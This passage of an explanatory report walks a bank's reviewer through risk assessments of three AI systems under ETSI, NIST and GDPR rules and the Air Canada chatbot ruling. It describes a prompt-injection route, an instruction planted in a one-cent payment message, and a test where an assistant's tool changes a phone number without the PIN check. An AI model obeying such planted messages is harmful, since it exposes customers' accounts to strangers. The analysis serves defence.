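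The Act's transparency rules already apply to both assistants. They took effect on 2 August 2026 despite the postponement, as Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* points out. People must know that they are dealing with an AI system unless this is obvious, so the bank adds a plain label to each chat window.

### Data, permissions and authors

ETSI requires the company to inventory a system's assets and their connections, and to give the system only the permissions it needs in other systems. NIST suggests that inventory entries include the underlying model and its version, known faults and the people who oversee the system. Article 35 requires the impact assessment to describe systematically how the bank will use the data.

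Financial regulators want similar records. In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, which supervises that country's banks, published draft guidelines on managing AI risk. Under the draft, a bank would keep an inventory of its AI uses and rate each by its impact, its complexity and how much the bank relies on it. The guidelines don't apply to a bank in the EU, but the ratings help Eva decide where to spend her time. An assistant that can change phone numbers has a much greater impact than one that only explains fees, even if both use the same model.

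The bank's inventory also lists everyone who can write text that the model reads.

| System | What it reads | What it can change | Who can write to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public assistant | Visitors' messages and 900 approved web pages | Nothing | Visitors and the bank's web editors |
| App assistant, as proposed | The customer's messages, profile and last 90 days of payments | Address, email address and phone number | The customer, anyone holding her unlocked phone and anyone who sends her money |
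| Complaints model | New complaints, and 200,000 old ones used for training | A complaint's place in the queue | Anyone with an email address |

ETSI requires checks on data and inputs, and NIST suggests testing how data flows through the system. Neither specifically asks for a list of authors, but without one the bank can't tell which inputs to check.

The list includes a route the call centre had overlooked. Each payment can carry a short message from the sender, and the app assistant reads these messages when a customer asks about her account. A stranger could send her one cent with an instruction for the model. Under David C's rule, an assistant that reads this message should have no more power over the account than the stranger does. The assistant can answer most questions from the dates and amounts of payments, without the messages.

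### Misuse scenarios

The ETSI standard requires companies to analyse threats to their AI systems. Its examples of AI-specific attacks are data poisoning, membership inference and model inversion, in which an attacker infers sensitive training data from a model's outputs. The standard's introduction mentions indirect prompt injection, but this provision doesn't, so a team that used the examples as a checklist would miss the one-cent payment attack. NIST includes prompt injection among the attacks to test for, and also suggests planning for foreseeable misuse and learning from past incidents.

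ETSI also requires developers to manage the risk from functions that a system doesn't need. The model behind the public assistant can read pictures, which visitors have no reason to send, so the bank turns this function off.

A scenario is easier to test if the bank specifies who does what and who is harmed. For the app assistant, the bank imagines a thief who picks up a customer's unlocked phone. He asks the assistant to replace her phone number with his, receives her login codes on his phone and empties her account over the next few days.

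The complaints model can do harm without an attacker if it gives a fraud victim's polite letter a mild score and she waits ten days for a response. An attacker could also flood the queue with furious messages.

The public assistant, too, is most likely to fail without an attacker. The bank introduces a charge for repaying a loan early, staff fail to update one of the 900 web pages, and the assistant keeps telling visitors that early repayment is free.

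### Liability for a wrong answer

The Air Canada case shows how a tribunal may treat such a mistake. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the airline's website chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page that gave the opposite policy. Moffatt bought two one-way tickets for a total of C$1,630.36 and applied within a week, but Air Canada refused the refund. An employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

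In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal applied the law of negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to prove that the airline owed a duty of care, that it negligently made an untrue or misleading statement, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result.

Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. The link to the correct page didn't help Air Canada, because customers had no reason to trust one part of the website more than another.

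Rivers awarded C$650.88, the difference between the fare Moffatt had paid and the reduced fare. With interest and tribunal fees, the total came to C$812.02.

The decision comes from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia and doesn't bind a court in Europe. Air Canada relied on terms in its contract with passengers but never gave the tribunal a copy, so a company that produced a clear contract term might do better. The airline didn't explain how its chatbot worked either, so the case may not have involved a language model. That hardly matters to the reasoning, because the tribunal treated the chatbot's answer like any other text on the company's website. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a lawyer's commentary, Sookman (2024) calls the decision a milestone but also an incremental step, since earlier law had dealt with people's liability for their pre-programmed tools.

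The bank should therefore plan to pay for its public assistant's mistakes. If the assistant misstates the early repayment charge for three weeks, and 40 customers rely on the wrong figure and lose €650 each, the bank owes €26,000. The bank can afford this, but it can't easily find the customers, because visitors don't log in. A notice telling visitors to check every answer might not help much if a court reasoned as Rivers did. Records of careful testing would be more useful, because the tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate.

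### Likelihood and loss

NIST defines risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how serious its consequences are, and suggests documenting both for each harm. For the app assistant, the call centre assumes that one chat in 10,000 is hostile, that 2% of hostile chats succeed and that each success costs €4,000.

hostile chats = 6,000,000 / 10,000 = 600

successful attacks = 0.02 × 600 = 12

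expected loss = 12 × €4,000 = €48,000 a year

The new power would save €90,000 a year, so the call centre recommends approval.

This estimate would be reasonable if each attempt had an independent 2% chance of success. In most years, between 5 and 19 attempts would succeed, for a loss of €20,000 to €76,000.

However, all 600 attempts target the same software. Suppose instead that in 98 years out of 100 nobody finds a method that works, and in the other two years every attempt succeeds. The average success rate is still 2% and the expected loss is still €48,000 a year, but in any given year the bank loses either nothing or €2.4 million.

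Even this assumes that the number of attackers stays the same, but once a method works, people share it and more attackers try it. The table shows what would happen if a method worked every time for 44 days, as long as the Instagram abuse lasted.

| Assumption | Successful attacks | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2% of attempts succeed throughout the year | 12 | €48,000 |
| Every attempt succeeds for 44 days, with the usual number of attackers | 72 | About €290,000 |
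| Every attempt succeeds for 44 days, with 100 attempts a day | 4,400 | €17.6 million |
| As above, but the bank stops the attacks after two days | 200 | €800,000 |

Nobody knows how likely such an outbreak is. If the bank puts the chance at 5% a year, outbreaks add €880,000 to the expected annual loss. At 1% they add €176,000, which is still more than the new power would save.

Eva can work out the highest chance of an outbreak at which the proposal would still save money, instead of choosing a figure herself. Subtracting the ordinary loss of €48,000 leaves €42,000 of the annual saving. On average, that covers a loss of €17.6 million only if the chance of an outbreak is below 0.24% a year, or about one in 420. The call centre can't show that its new tool is that safe. NIST warns against relying too much on numbers without understanding their limits, and suggests documenting any risk that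 a company can't measure.

The impact assessment under Article 35 has to consider the risk to customers, not just the bank's costs. The main harm from the complaints model is delay. If it misses 5% of the 6,000 urgent complaints, 300 people wait up to ten days for help they need at once. Eva asks for the number of people affected because their waiting time, converted into euros, might look small beside the salaries saved.

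The 300 missed complaints may also come disproportionately from some groups of customers. NIST notes that language models may work less well for some languages and dialects. Suppose 600 of the urgent complaints come from people writing in a second language, and the model misses 20% of those but only 3.3% of the others. The total is still 300 (120 from second-language writers and 180 from other customers), so the average miss rate of 5% would hide the difference between the two groups.

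### Tests with the thresholds set first

ETSI requires testing before deployment and recommends independent testers with relevant skills. NIST suggests setting minimum standards for approval and checking that the testers didn't help develop the model. Article 32 of the GDPR requires security appropriate to the risk and a process for testing it regularly, so a single test before launch isn't enough.

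Eva sets her thresholds before anyone runs the tests. Otherwise a team that wanted to launch could decide afterwards that its result was good enough.

For the public assistant, she allows at most 1% of answers about fees and interest rates to be wrong. It gets 12 of 400 test questions wrong, or 3%, mostly because the model confuses two similar accounts. The developers change the system so that ordinary code copies each figure in an answer from the bank's price list. They then test it on 400 new questions, because the change might have improved its answers only to the old ones. It gets two wrong, or 0.5%.

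For the app assistant, Eva requires that no tester change another customer's details, either from outside or with that customer's unlocked phone. The testers make 3,000 attempts using false stories and planted payment messages. Of these, 41 get past the model, but an authorisation check in ordinary code stops them all. With no successes in 3,000 attempts, the statistical rule of three suggests a success rate below about 0.1% for similar attacks.

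The testers then pick up an unlocked phone and ask the assistant to change the number. This works 20 times out of 20. The app's form requires the customer's PIN before saving a new number, but the assistant's tool saves it by a different route that doesn't require the PIN. As at Meta, better resistance to prompt injection wouldn't have helped. The call centre's estimate of 2% was an average over many kinds of attack, including this one, which works in every test.

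Eva decides that the complaints model may miss at most 5% of urgent complaints overall and 10% from any group of customers. Staff label 2,000 old urgent complaints, and the model misses 100 of them, which just meets the overall limit. But it misses 40 of the 200 from second-language writers, or 20%, so it fails. The department also tests the simpler option from the start of the assessment, having employees skim the same complaints for 30 seconds each. They miss 20% in both groups.

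### Controls and what remains

NIST lists four possible responses to a serious risk: reduce it, transfer it, avoid it or accept it. ETSI lets companies consider the cost of a control and their own tolerance for risk. Article 32 of the GDPR also takes cost into account, along with how likely and severe the harm to people would be. Insurance is a common way to transfer a risk, but it would only repay the bank and wouldn't get a fraud victim's letter read any sooner.

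The developers offer to add the PIN check to the app assistant's tool. This would stop a thief who doesn't know the PIN, but the customer shouldn't type her PIN into the chat, because the bank stores the conversation. She would have to enter it on a separate screen. The existing form already provides one, so the assistant can open that form instead. If half of the people who now phone use the form, the bank still saves €45,000 a year without creating a new way to change a number.

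The bank also removes senders' messages from payments before the model reads them. After any change of phone number, it holds payments to new recipients for 24 hours and sends a warning to the old number. Some honest customers will have to wait a day to pay a builder or a landlord, but a thief who has learned the PIN will have less time to empty an account unnoticed.

The complaints model fails the assessment when used alone, but an employee can skim the complaints it doesn't flag. The model flags 5,700 of the 6,000 urgent complaints and wrongly flags 5,400 of the other 54,000. This leaves 48,900 unflagged complaints a year for the employee to skim, or about 196 per working day. The table compares the options.

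| Method | Urgent complaints missed in a year | Time spent skimming per working day |
|---|---|---|
| Staff skim every complaint | 1,200 | 2 hours |
| The model alone | 300 | None |
| The model, then staff skim what it didn't flag | About 60 | 1 hour 38 minutes |

The figure of 60 assumes that staff still miss one in five when they skim only the complaints the model didn't flag. They may miss fewer, because a person can recognise a serious problem in a polite letter, or more if they start to trust the model and skim carelessly. When a company uses human oversight to control a risk, ETSI requires it to verify the technical measures that support that oversight. The bank slips ten old urgent complaints into the unflagged pile each month and counts how many the staff find.

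With this control, the model meets both of Eva's limits. It would miss about 24 of the 600 urgent complaints from second-language writers, or 4%, which is still more than four times the rate for other customers. Sixty people a year would still wait too long. This is the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains after controls are applied, and ETSI warns companies to expect a higher level of it in AI systems.

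### A named person decides

NIST suggests giving the test results to people with the authority to approve a release, and documenting the trade-offs behind the decision. One of ETSI's 13 principles concerns human responsibility for AI systems. Neither requires a single named approver, but having one is practical because each member of a committee may assume that somebody else has read the test results.

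Eva can decide more freely than the head of the call centre because she has no savings target. The GDPR requires her to ask the bank's data protection officer for advice on the impact assessment. If the assessment shows a high risk that the bank can't reduce, the bank must consult the data protection authority before it starts processing the data.

For each proposal, Eva records her decision, the results she relied on and what remains uncertain. She also names an event that would make her reconsider. Otherwise, an approval for a harmless assistant can remain in force while other departments add tools to it one at a time. ETSI requires companies to repeat their threat analysis when someone adds or changes a setting, and Article 35 calls for a review when the risk changes.

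### Monitoring and shutdown

ETSI requires companies to log what users and the system do, but only recommends that they analyse the logs. A bank could therefore meet the requirement without anyone reading the logs. NIST suggests monitoring a system after launch and setting criteria in advance for switching it off.

Whether an alarm works depends on what it counts. Customers make about 411 contact changes a day. A hundred fraudulent ones would raise this to 511, an increase of 24%, which could be mistaken for a busy Monday. An alarm set at double the usual number would not go off. But on a normal day only five customers change their phone number and then try to pay a new recipient within 24 hours. If 100 thieves did the same, the count would rise to 105, which is 21 times the normal number. The bank therefore sets the alarm at 15 and includes phone number changes made by any route, including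 the form and the call centre.

An employee checks 50 of the public assistant's answers about fees each week and repeats the 400-question test whenever the price list changes. If the assistant gives a wrong figure, the bank turns off answers about that product, publishes a correction, and honours the wrong answer for customers who relied on it. Customers may need proof of what the assistant said, such as the screenshot Moffatt had, so the bank keeps the public assistant's conversations for 18 months and lets visitors download their own.

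ETSI requires companies to create, test and maintain an incident plan and a recovery plan. NIST notes that the fallback can be a manual process. The bank's duty manager can switch off any of the systems at night without calling Eva, and staff rehearse this twice a year. If the public assistant is off, visitors go back to the search box. If the complaints model is off, staff skim every complaint, which takes them 22 more minutes a day, and they miss more of the urgent ones.

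A supplier can also change a model when there has been no security incident. ETSI recommends that developers treat a major update as a new version and test its security again. The bank's contract therefore gives it access to both versions for 60 days, so that it can repeat its own tests before the supplier withdraws the old one.

### Three decisions

Eva approves the public assistant for one year. It can't read customer records or change anything, its answers about fees met the threshold after the repair, and the bank can afford to pay for the mistakes it expects. The approval covers only this version. Eva will reopen it if anyone proposes to connect the assistant to customer accounts or give it a tool, because the assistant could then do more harm than it can by giving a wrong answer.

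She refuses to let the app assistant change contact details. It may explain the process and open the form, where ordinary code checks the PIN. She would have refused even if the developers had added the PIN check to the tool, because the bank would have had to protect a second route for very little benefit. A more resistant model wouldn't be enough to change her mind. She will reconsider if the bank introduces a proof of identity that someone holding the customer's unlocked phone can't supply, and if independent testers then fail to get past it.

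The complaints model gets a six-month trial, provided that staff skim every unflagged complaint by the end of the next working day. The model's scores may affect only the order in which staff read complaints, not loan decisions or how the bank treats a customer later. Eva will reopen the decision if the combined process misses more than 10% of urgent complaints from any group in a month, or if a manager asks to save an hour and 38 minutes a day by ending the skimming.
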